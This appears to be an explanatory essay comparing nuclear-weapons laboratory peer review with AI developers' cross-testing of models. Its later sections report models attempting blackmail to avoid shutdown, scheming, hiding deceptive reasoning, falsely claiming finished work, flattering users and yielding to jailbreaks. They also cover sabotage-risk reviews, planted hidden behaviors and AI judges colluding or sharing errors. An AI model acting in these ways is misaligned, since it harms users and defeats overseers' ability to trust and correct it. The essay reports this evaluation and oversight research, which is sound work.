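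Laboratories also send different problems to inside and outside reviewers. Patrick Garcia of Los Alamos told the committee that when inspectors find a possible defect in a stored weapon and its effect or remedy is unclear, the laboratory may hold an in-house review. It brings in external reviewers when the effect could be significant and it wants the design laboratories to agree. External reviewers would therefore deal with more serious defects than in-house reviewers do, even if they were no better at finding them.

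A short list of memorable cases can't show how often inside and outside reviewers succeed. The laboratories also chose which cases to present, and they had good reason to choose ones that made their reviews look useful. That doesn't mean they hid failures, and Sandia's staff volunteered that their own reviewers had missed the error.

Secrecy removes more of the evidence. Livermore's agenda included sessions on reviews prompted by particular problems, titled "Cushion," "W88" and "Pit Lifetimes/Plutonium Aging." Of the three, only plutonium ageing appears among the cases in the public report. The other two may have been routine or too sensitive to publish, and they may have included a rival laboratory's greatest success or worst failure at finding a problem.

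NNSA could get better evidence without another nuclear test. It could put deliberate mistakes into copies of old calculations and give the same copies to colleagues in the laboratory that made them, to the other design laboratory and to outside specialists. It could then record what each group found, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised. The results would show more about how well reviewers catch calculation errors than about how well they foresee a failure nobody has imagined, but they would at least compare the reviewers on the same work.

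### What the committee recommended

The committee concluded that peer review at all three laboratories was "healthy and robust." It was far more worried about design competition, which it wanted to revive with prototypes. Its evidence on peer review supports the more modest conclusion that several kinds of reviewer have been useful and that outsiders sometimes notice what insiders miss.

The committee's recommendations fit that conclusion better. Apart from the major reviews for annual assessments and life-extension programs, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to invite or what to do with the findings. The committee wanted short guidance, with more rigorous reviews where the work required them. Sandia finalized its own written guidance six days after the committee's visit. The committee wanted Sandia to use more outside experts, in line with that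 guidance.

Some of these outsiders could come through the laboratories' growing work for other government agencies. In fiscal year 2013 such work provided 36 percent of Sandia's budget, 18 percent of Livermore's and 9 percent of Los Alamos's. The National Academies committee expected this work to widen the pool of reviewers to include laboratory staff outside the weapons programs and people from the agencies and companies they worked with. For example, a radar engineer from a defense company might be able to check a warhead's radar without having designed a warhead.

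Few such people could check a nuclear explosive package. The committee therefore also recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep separate design capabilities and keep using different methods. It acknowledged that this would cost more but judged that the benefits would probably outweigh the cost. It did not estimate either.

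## How independent the two laboratories remain in 2026

Since 1992, Los Alamos and Livermore have reviewed each other's work much more often, but they have also had fewer reasons to compete and now share more equipment. They still have separate directors, designers and computer codes.

### Managers in common

The University of California managed Los Alamos from 1943 and Livermore from 1952. The laboratories became fierce rivals even though they had the same manager throughout the years when both were testing weapons.

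The government later opened both contracts to bidders. In 2006 a company formed by the university, Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International took over Los Alamos. A year later a second company, formed by the same four partners and Battelle, took over Livermore. The Los Alamos contract changed hands again in 2018, when Battelle and Texas A&M replaced the engineering firms as the university's partners. In 2026 Battelle and the university still help run both laboratories.

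A partner with a share in both contracts has little to gain if one laboratory embarrasses the other. But the Cold War suggests that a common manager doesn't prevent rivalry as long as the laboratories have separate leaders, as they still do, and something to compete for.

NNSA, which pays for the weapons work at both laboratories, may be a stronger common influence than the contractors. On February 11, 2026, David Beck, who runs the agency's weapons programs, sent the laboratories and plants a single list of "transformation objectives" to meet by the end of 2028. According to *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity* (Salem, 2026), Beck wanted their plans for meeting the objectives by March 7. Even if the two laboratories use different codes, the same tight deadlines might lead them to skip the same checks.

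### Fewer people who remember a test

Some senior people have worked at both laboratories. Michael Anastasio left his job as director of Livermore in 2006 to run Los Alamos, and his successor there, Charles McMillan, had spent more than 20 years at Livermore. Such people make well-informed reviewers because they know which calculations the other laboratory's designers distrust. They also bring their old habits, and if enough designers moved, the laboratories would gradually come to make the same assumptions. There is no public count of how many designers have moved.

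Both laboratories are losing the staff who worked on nuclear tests at the same time. A designer who was 30 at the last American test, in September 1992, would be 64 now. The National Academies committee forecast that almost nobody with test experience would be left by now, though NNSA has not published a current figure.

As veterans of nuclear testing retire, the laboratories mainly lose competence, but they also become more alike. The veterans at each laboratory learned from different failures, while their successors at both learn about those failures from records. The National Academies committee wanted the laboratories to write down their review methods and the lessons of testing before the remaining veterans retired. Written guidance can preserve a list of past mistakes, but it is less useful for teaching designers how much to trust their own predictions.

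Younger designers do have more design work than their predecessors had in 2015, when the committee complained that the approved refurbishments were largely rebuilds of old designs. Livermore's W87-1, for a new land-based missile, is the first warhead since the Cold War in which every part will be newly made, although its design draws on earlier ones. Some of the necessary knowledge has disappeared. The factory that once made plutonium pits closed in 1989, and Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said her designers were reading its original build books "to understand what the secret recipe was," according to MacInnes (2026), in *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?*

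### Separate codes on shared computers

The laboratories have stayed most independent in their methods. In 2023 Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia had equal shares of time on Sierra, a supercomputer at Livermore. But each laboratory developed its own codes for simulating weapons. Mark Herrmann, who ran weapons physics and design at Livermore, told Bartman that this was "a very explicit decision."

Sharing the computer does little harm to the laboratories' independence. The disputed choices, such as how to describe a material under pressure or which approximation to use, are in the codes and the data. A fault in the machine could affect both laboratories' results, but they could catch it by running the same problem on another computer. Los Alamos will also have two new supercomputers of its own, Mission and Vision, under plans that NNSA (2026) announced in July.

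Separate codes make the laboratories less likely to make the same mistake, unless the mistake comes from the old test records they share.

Artificial intelligence could become another influence that the two laboratories share. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), by NNSA's administrator, describes a plan to link the weapons laboratories' supercomputers and combine them with AI and the government's classified data, partly to improve warhead designs. In an early demonstration, scientists used a commercial AI model and supercomputers at both design laboratories to design Aires Tide, a vehicle for measuring the conditions a weapon would meet in flight.

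Aires Tide is not a nuclear explosive package, and Williams did not say that AI had replaced either laboratory's weapons codes. But if designers at both laboratories use the same AI model to write parts of their codes or suggest approximations, any mistake it tends to make could end up in both, leaving the codes less independent than they looked. The laboratories could limit this risk by using different models, or by keeping AI out of one side's calculations when they compare results.

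### One laboratory makes the other's plutonium cores

During the Cold War each design laboratory tried to have every kind of expertise and equipment it needed. Now they specialize. Livermore has the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, and Los Alamos has a machine that takes x-ray images of mock weapons as they implode. Scientists from each laboratory use the other's facility, and the two are jointly building an accelerator for subcritical experiments in Nevada. Los Alamos leads the project, and Livermore is developing the power source.

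Building two of everything would be wasteful, and a good shared experiment can do more than another calculation. In the 1960s, data from nuclear tests suggested that some of the energy designers expected was missing. The puzzle lasted for decades, even though the laboratories had separate codes. Bartman recounts how Livermore's Omar Hurricane then led experiments, some of them at the laser, that helped solve it. The disadvantage is that both laboratories may now rely on a measurement that only one facility can make, which would make it harder to repeat the kind of cross-check that exposed the x-ray laser's false signal.

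Livermore also depends on Los Alamos for the W87-1's detonators and plutonium pits, and it can't finish the warhead without them. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, told a House subcommittee in April that NNSA wants Los Alamos to be able to make at least 100 pits by the end of 2028, then more than 60 a year. A second pit factory, in South Carolina, is still under construction.

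If the first pits Los Alamos makes for the W87-1 differed slightly from Livermore's design, Livermore would have to decide whether the difference mattered. Both laboratories would have a reason to accept the pits, because rejecting them would delay Livermore's warhead and embarrass Los Alamos. A Livermore scientist who found fault with the pits would be creating problems for Livermore's own program, rather than for a rival's as in the Cold War. Livermore's director will still have to vouch for the finished warhead every year, however.

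As pressure to produce pits grows, pressure to accept borderline ones may grow too. Spaulding and Asplund, who oppose the buildup, argued in October 2026 that NNSA was cutting corners on safety to speed up production.

### The proposal to build a prototype every few years

The National Academies committee did not think mutual review could replace competition. It worried most that nobody was practicing the whole design of a nuclear weapon, from first concept to engineered prototype, so it proposed a new competition perhaps once every five years.

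Los Alamos and Livermore would each design a nuclear device, and Sandia would supply the non-nuclear parts. The factories and one of the armed services would also take part. Each device would have to be close enough to a proven design for experts to agree that the laboratories could certify it without a nuclear test. The teams would build the devices and run non-nuclear experiments, including some that implode a mock device with a harmless substitute for the plutonium. The devices would not be flight-tested or enter the stockpile.

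The committee imagined a few dozen people working on each competition, with more in the first year. It gave no estimate of the extra cost but expected it to be modest, because the work would use skills already funded by science and engineering budgets, which came to about $548 million in fiscal year 2015. The competitions could plausibly improve peer review, since designers would find out whether their ideas could be manufactured, and each laboratory would have a new design to criticize without putting a real weapon program at risk.

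The committee knew that its proposal would be controversial. Critics could say that practicing the design and production of new weapons would let the United States make them quickly, and so encourage an arms race. Opponents of the replacement warhead had used the same argument. The committee answered that Congress had already authorized prototypes of foreign weapons for intelligence purposes, and that the proposal was consistent with the spirit of those laws.

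That shows the idea had some political support, but it doesn't answer the objection. Another government would see two American laboratories building new nuclear devices and would have only Washington's word that the devices would stay out of the stockpile. The requirement to stay close to proven designs would limit both how threatening the devices were and how much the designers learned.

Congress responded to the worry about skills in the defense act for fiscal year 2016, which created a "stockpile responsiveness" program to exercise the abilities needed to design, make and field nuclear weapons. But there is no public sign that NNSA has held the regular competitions the committee wanted.

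Prototypes have since returned in a different form. In 2025 NNSA set up a Rapid Capabilities Team with people from across the laboratories and factories. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities* gives the team's aim as fielding new weapons in three to five years instead of ten. In his April testimony, Williams said NNSA intended to demonstrate each new system within two years and deliver a usable weapon within another two. According to Liang's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (2026), the agency requested $499 million for this and related work in fiscal year 2027, up from $305 million for the equivalent offices the year before.

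NNSA has a combined team and wants to deploy the results, whereas the committee had wanted rival teams to build devices that nobody would deploy. NNSA's approach will give designers the practice they lacked in 2015, but perhaps less experience of criticizing a competing team's design. The arms-race objection is also stronger when the prototypes are meant to become weapons. Williams rejected that objection, writing that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, and that being able to field new weapons quickly would discourage rival countries from developing their own.

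### Who is designing what

The government has divided the current work fairly evenly:

| Program | Design laboratory | Status in 2026 | NNSA's request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-13 bomb | Los Alamos | In production; first unit finished in May 2025 | $46 million |
| W80-4, air-launched cruise missile | Livermore | First complete warhead due in 2027 | $1 billion |
| W80-5, sea-launched cruise missile | Livermore | In development | None; NNSA is spending $2 billion from a 2025 law |
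| W87-1, land-based missile | Livermore | First warhead due in the early 2030s | $913 million |
| W93, submarine missile | Los Alamos | Production due to start in the mid-2030s | $1.1 billion |

The budgets cover work at many sites, so they don't show how much each laboratory receives. The newest program, the W80-5, is a variant of Livermore's W80-4. In January 2026 the heads of weapons work at Livermore and Sandia called its schedule "more aggressive," according to Salem (2026), in *W80-5 “just came up,” will go on SLCM-N, weapons directors say*.

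Each laboratory has a major warhead in development, and Los Alamos also has pit production, so neither needs to take work from the other. This gives them less reason to raise false alarms about each other's designs. It also gives Livermore less reason to search hard for faults in Los Alamos's W93, especially if its designers are busy with three warheads of their own.

The two laboratories could still compete to design a future weapon. In the 2027 budget, Liang found hints of an air-delivered weapon that is probably a bunker-buster, a weapon called the WXX, and a future submarine warhead. At least two of the three appear to be in early studies, when the government could still ask both laboratories for designs. The government has not publicly announced a contest for any of them, though a classified one is possible.

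### Whether anyone has time to review

NNSA officials told GAO that the agency was busier than it had been in three decades. It was running five warhead programs while rebuilding the factories that would supply them. Several construction projects are late. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* reports that a new uranium plant's main building is about six years behind schedule.

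Williams told Congress that NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. In an interview that August, he said the science of maintaining weapons without tests was essential but had come "at the expense of production" (Salem (2026), in *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*).

So far, the change of emphasis has not led NNSA to ask for less money for science. It requested $4.6 billion for stockpile research, technology and engineering in fiscal year 2027, up from the $4.2 billion it requested the year before. But the 2027 figure includes the $499 million for rapid weapons development. Money also can't quickly produce more people who can review a nuclear explosive package. GAO found that NNSA had collected estimates of the scientific workforce it would need over the next 20 years but had not fully assessed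 them. After GAO recommended a proper analysis, the agency outlined steps toward one.

There are no public figures on how much time designers spend on reviews, so it's impossible to tell whether their workload has already reduced that time. The legally required red teams are the least likely to be cut back, and the many less formal reviews are the easiest for a busy manager to postpone.

The rapid programs will be a harder test because they leave less time for review. In 2006 the laboratories took about five months to submit their designs for the replacement warhead, criticize each other's and revise their own. A similar exchange would take about a fifth of the two years that NNSA now allows for demonstrating a new system. Managers could save time by starting the review while the design is still changing, but the reviewers might then approve a design different from the one the factories build.

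### No merger, and no clear policy on testing

Galvin's task force effectively proposed merging the laboratories in 1995, but nobody appears to have publicly proposed it in 2026. In August, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced new operating rules for laboratories, plants and sites, the closest thing to a reorganization that year. Closing a design laboratory would be hard to justify while there are five warheads to build. Consolidation is more likely to continue one function at a time, through shared teams and facilities that only one laboratory has.

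US policy on nuclear testing is less clear. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official in charge of arms control, repeated that the United States would return to testing on an "equal basis" with other countries. He added that this did not mean huge atmospheric explosions, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. Beck's memo that month told the laboratories to "execute the president's directive" on testing by the end of 2028, but nobody publicly explained what the directive required.

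Kimball (2026) wrote in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that NNSA and Strategic Command had both reaffirmed that they saw no technical need for explosive nuclear tests. He wrote the essay for the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing. In July, GAO still described the moratorium as in force. On September 30, NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting other countries' nuclear tests.

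The moratorium now depends mostly on the president. The 1992 law banned American underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and the Congressional Research Service points out that several countries have done so since.

A return to nuclear testing might not settle arguments between the laboratories as it once did. Under a 2022 policy, the government planned to be ready within 36 months to explode a weapon from the stockpile with only "limited diagnostics." Such a test could show whether that weapon worked but might reveal little about which laboratory's model was right. If officials tested a weapon to send a message to Russia or China, they would have no particular reason to pick one the laboratories disagreed about.

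## AI developers testing each other's models since 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Like Los Alamos and Livermore, the two companies are rivals that do similar work. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) suggests that the AI boom might have come later without their "intense rivalry". But the companies gave each other much less access than the weapons laboratories do, and they published their findings for anyone to read, both on August 27.

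### How the tests worked

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests. The reviewers could ask a model almost anything, but an API doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

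OpenAI tested whether the models followed their original instructions when a user tried to override them, and whether they resisted "jailbreaks," prompts written to get around a model's training. It also tested whether they made up facts or schemed. For the scheming tests, designed with the evaluator Apollo Research, OpenAI put each model in 13 simulated jobs. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that would have helped it. In another, it had an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it had finished. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model and counted how often the model misbehaved.

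Anthropic used AI agents based on Claude to generate thousands of simulated interactions with the models, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of the company's report. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns. Researchers also wrote fictional situations in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

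### What each company found

Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI's other three models were much more willing than Claude to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. Every model flattered users to some extent and attempted blackmail in some scenarios to keep itself running.

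In OpenAI's tests, both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at protecting a secret password, but they were easier to fool by rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past. They refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in the tests for made-up facts. OpenAI found almost no difference in scheming between the two companies' models. However, o3 usually wrote out its plans to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided such language in its reasoning, which made its deception harder to spot.

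OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results appeared in August 2025, so the review was already dated when it was published. A warhead stays in service for decades, so a reviewer who misses a fault one year can look again the next, whereas an AI model may have a successor within months.

The companies may not have learned much about their own models from the tests. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had already seen similar results for its reasoning models. It valued the more unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, but its list of lessons includes no serious fault that it first heard about from Anthropic. The National Academies committee had likewise found few reviews at the weapons laboratories that changed a program's course. The public did gain access to a competitor's account of the models that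 then powered ChatGPT.

### Tests built for one company's models

A company testing a rival's models can get a misleading result unintentionally, as OpenAI's jailbreak tests showed. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways, and used an automated grader to score the answers. Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the answers marked as failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. In one example, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away tenants with babies or disabilities. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which recommended lawful criteria such as income and rental history.

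OpenAI's grader made Anthropic, a competitor, look worse, whereas the faulty instrument had made Livermore's own x-ray laser look better. OpenAI had little commercial reason to question its grader, but did so anyway. A company that wanted to hurt Anthropic could have just published the raw scores.

Other tests probably made Claude look better than it was. In one set, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had found by attacking particular models. Claude did well, but OpenAI pointed out that it might have weaknesses these prompts didn't test. Most of Anthropic's tools didn't follow OpenAI's recommended way of using its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out o3-pro because it didn't work with the API that best suited Anthropic's tools. Livermore also had to learn an unfamiliar design when it took over the W80,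 but it had the warhead's full test history.

### Would a rival exaggerate or go easy?

A rival developer is well placed to review a model because it has built similar ones, knows what tends to go wrong in training them and already has a set of tests. It may also win customers if it finds a serious fault, which gives it a reason to look for one but is also a reason to distrust it.

A rival could exaggerate by choosing which figure to report. On one factual test, OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but Claude refused many more questions. Suppose two models each face 100 questions and get half of their answers right. The first answers 30 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the second answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The first model's developer can truthfully report that the second makes more than three times as many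 mistakes, and the second's developer can truthfully reply that the first gives less than a third as many correct answers. A laboratory director with a technical staff can ask for both figures, but a customer may see only the one in the headline.

Neither company seems to have taken advantage of this in 2025. Anthropic ranked a competitor's model above its own, and OpenAI reported that Claude did best at resisting users who contradicted its instructions. This is good evidence that both companies reported honestly, but weaker evidence that they searched for flaws as hard as they could. Each knew that the other would publish on the same day, which gave both a reason to be polite.

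OpenAI and Anthropic also had interests in common. Both would suffer if the public decided that AI models were too dangerous to use, much as both weapons laboratories stood to lose if reviewers decided that nobody could certify the replacement warhead without a test. Microsoft has invested in both companies, so it has little to gain if either damages the other. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent and reported that Microsoft had booked a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter.

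### The agreement that fell through

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests because of a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that in 2026 the companies tried again to arrange tests. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the proposed agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, through an API, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

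Ehsan reported that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. The idea still has prominent supporters. Elon Musk has suggested something similar, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, called it "the smartest safety idea in months."

Even a signed agreement would have given reviewers access only after the model's public release. Government evaluators have had earlier access. In December 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, described how American and British government institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 and given OpenAI their findings before the model's release. The two institutes, which had no competing models to sell, ran separate but complementary tests.

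There is no public sign of another exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, or of one involving Google DeepMind. But a company can test competitors' public models without an exchange. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an October 2025 study that used more than 300,000 queries to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In July 2026 the blog added case studies of several developers' models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such tests avoid long negotiations, but the developer being tested has no obligation to relax its safeguards or answer the criticism.

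### METR, a reviewer with no model to sell

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has seen much more of Anthropic's internal evidence than OpenAI saw in the 2025 exercise. METR's first full review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic removed commercially sensitive passages from the public version of its report, but showed them to METR and asked whether the cuts were appropriate.

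METR has also criticized Anthropic in public. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) did not think another Anthropic report "adequately supports its conclusion" about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

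These reviews start from an argument Anthropic wrote. In 2025 METR said outside evaluators should also make their own assessments, and it has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

In 2025, Anthropic let METR read commercially sensitive passages that it could hardly have shown to OpenAI, a direct competitor. For questions that depend on a company's secrets, an outsider that doesn't sell models may therefore be a better reviewer than a rival with more expertise.

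METR has weaknesses too. It sees only what the developer agrees to show it, and it acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. METR's 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed an Anthropic report that relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR also doesn't build models like Claude, so by the National Academies committee's standard, it may be a peer on designing tests but is closer to an adviser on training models.

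Anthropic also asked an in-house team to review the 2025 sabotage report. That team saw the same unredacted text as METR, and Anthropic published both reviews. The National Academies committee had no case in which colleagues and outsiders reviewed the same work. One pair of reviews can't show which kind of reviewer is better, but AI companies could run a larger comparison. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviors. An in-house team, a rival developer and METR could each search these models, and the researchers would know how many of the planted behaviors each had missed.

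### How the conditions differ

The main differences between the weapons laboratories and the AI reviews follow from who owns the work and who reads the findings:

| | Los Alamos and Livermore, yearly assessment | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | One government owns and funds both | Commercial rivals | Outside evaluator |
| Access | All inspection and nuclear test data | Public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Unredacted reports and some internal evidence |
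| Who receives the findings | The responsible laboratory's director, who summarizes them for Washington | Everyone | Everyone, after redactions |
| What the reviewer gains from finding a fault | No contract or funding | Possibly customers | No sales |
| Legal duty | Red teams required, independent assessment teams optional | None | None |

Publication makes it harder for a company to play down an unwelcome finding the way a laboratory director could. Outsiders could compare the two companies' reports and judge the criticism. But publication also shows the customer a rival's criticism, as happened with the replacement warhead in 2006. VentureBeat presented the AI results partly as advice to businesses choosing a model.

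The companies could avoid some of this by exchanging findings privately first, with a fixed date for publication. The developer would have time to show that a grader was wrong or to fix a real fault, but would not be able to suppress the result.

### Secrets, lawsuits and competition law

Reviewers at the weapons laboratories learn from each other, which is an attraction of the system there but would be a threat to an AI company. Ehsan pointed out that a rival who probes a model learns its capabilities, safeguards and weaknesses, which trade secret law would normally protect. The rival could also save the model's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The 2026 draft agreement's promise not to keep data would have reduced that risk, but testers could still remember good ideas.

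Another reason for lawyers to be wary is that a rival's warning could become evidence in a lawsuit if the company releases the model anyway. Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". This liability would give a warning some force, which Roy Woodruff's memos about the x-ray laser lacked, but it could also persuade a company that it is safer not to ask rivals to test its models.

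Competition law adds to the uncertainty. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, an American law against agreements that restrict competition. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The suit is about the pace of development, but it could also discourage companies from discussing tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. The plaintiffs say that no waiver exists, and treat the request as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

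OpenAI was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind without waiting for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Publishing test results is probably easier to defend than an agreement to hold back a model whenever a competitor objects. Rivals therefore have a harder time attaching consequences to their reviews. Los Alamos and Livermore don't have this problem because the government owns both and can order them to cooperate.

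### Who should do the testing?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

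Testing before release would be a clear improvement on the 2025 exercise. However, a body run by the companies would be open to Mello's complaint about the weapons laboratories, that reviewers protect each other's programs. Ehsan raised a similar worry, that two dominant companies could certify each other and make it harder for smaller ones to compete, without making anyone much safer.

Ehsan also argued that cross-testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary. The first company to accept it creates a written record of its faults, while companies that stay out avoid one. A legal requirement for everyone would remove that disadvantage, but lawmakers would still have to decide who should do the testing. If rivals did it, the law would have to give them access to unreleased models, which companies have been least willing to share.

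As a compromise, rivals could write the tests and an evaluator such as METR or a government institute could run them. Some of the necessary software exists, since Anthropic has published Petri, a tool for automated testing. The evaluator could run OpenAI's best tests on an unreleased Claude model without showing OpenAI the answers. This would lose some of the rival's skill, because a good tester reads one answer before deciding what to ask next. But competitors could still contribute their knowledge of how models fail without learning each other's secrets.

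## AI models as reviewers of other AI models

AI companies rarely test each other's models, but AI models check the work of other models all the time. They grade answers, look for bugs in code and supply the scores that developers use to train new models. The reviewer is often a copy of the model that did the work. A model from another developer would be more like a rival laboratory, if it makes different mistakes.

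### Two early proposals

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which side gave the most true and useful information. One side wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge can then focus on the point in dispute instead of working through the whole problem.

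In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can check. A judge with limited time can directly verify answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels, debate between two agents raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

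The debate proposal assumed that the judge could recognize the better argument and that the honest side could find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that finding that argument might take the honest side an exponential number of steps, and they designed versions of debate that need far fewer. But the two sides didn't have to come from different developers. The agents were to learn by playing against themselves, so they would have the same gaps in their knowledge even though their goals were opposed.

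Eric Drexler relied more on variety among AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals, and described a collection of separate services for different tasks. He argued that such systems could check one another and would find it hard to collude. This assumes that developers keep the systems separate and make them differ in ways that matter. Some critics expected very capable systems to find ways to cooperate anyway.

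During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore had opposing interests and different methods. A copy of an AI model can have an opposing goal, but it has the same training as the original.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Two models can each answer half the questions on a test correctly and fail on completely different ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compared how often models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

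similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two models each get 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree 82 percent of the time. If they agree 91 percent of the time instead, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each answer.

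One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others from different developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which is how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so some agreement above the random rate is to be expected. But pairs of more accurate models again picked the same wrong answer more often.

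Having the same developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for other features of the models. One Google model and one from a smaller company, Writer, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who buys models from two companies may therefore get opinions that are far from independent.

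The pattern also holds for newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err on 8 percent of the pairs, a correlation of 0.56 means the second catches only about 40 percent of the first's errors, compared with 92 percent if their errors were independent. In a larger group of six leading models, the average correlation between models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's three Gemini models.

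Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, a standard estimate of how many independent judges they are worth is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among the nine models on a panel, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones, with a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate. Adding five of them to the six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, while a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent.

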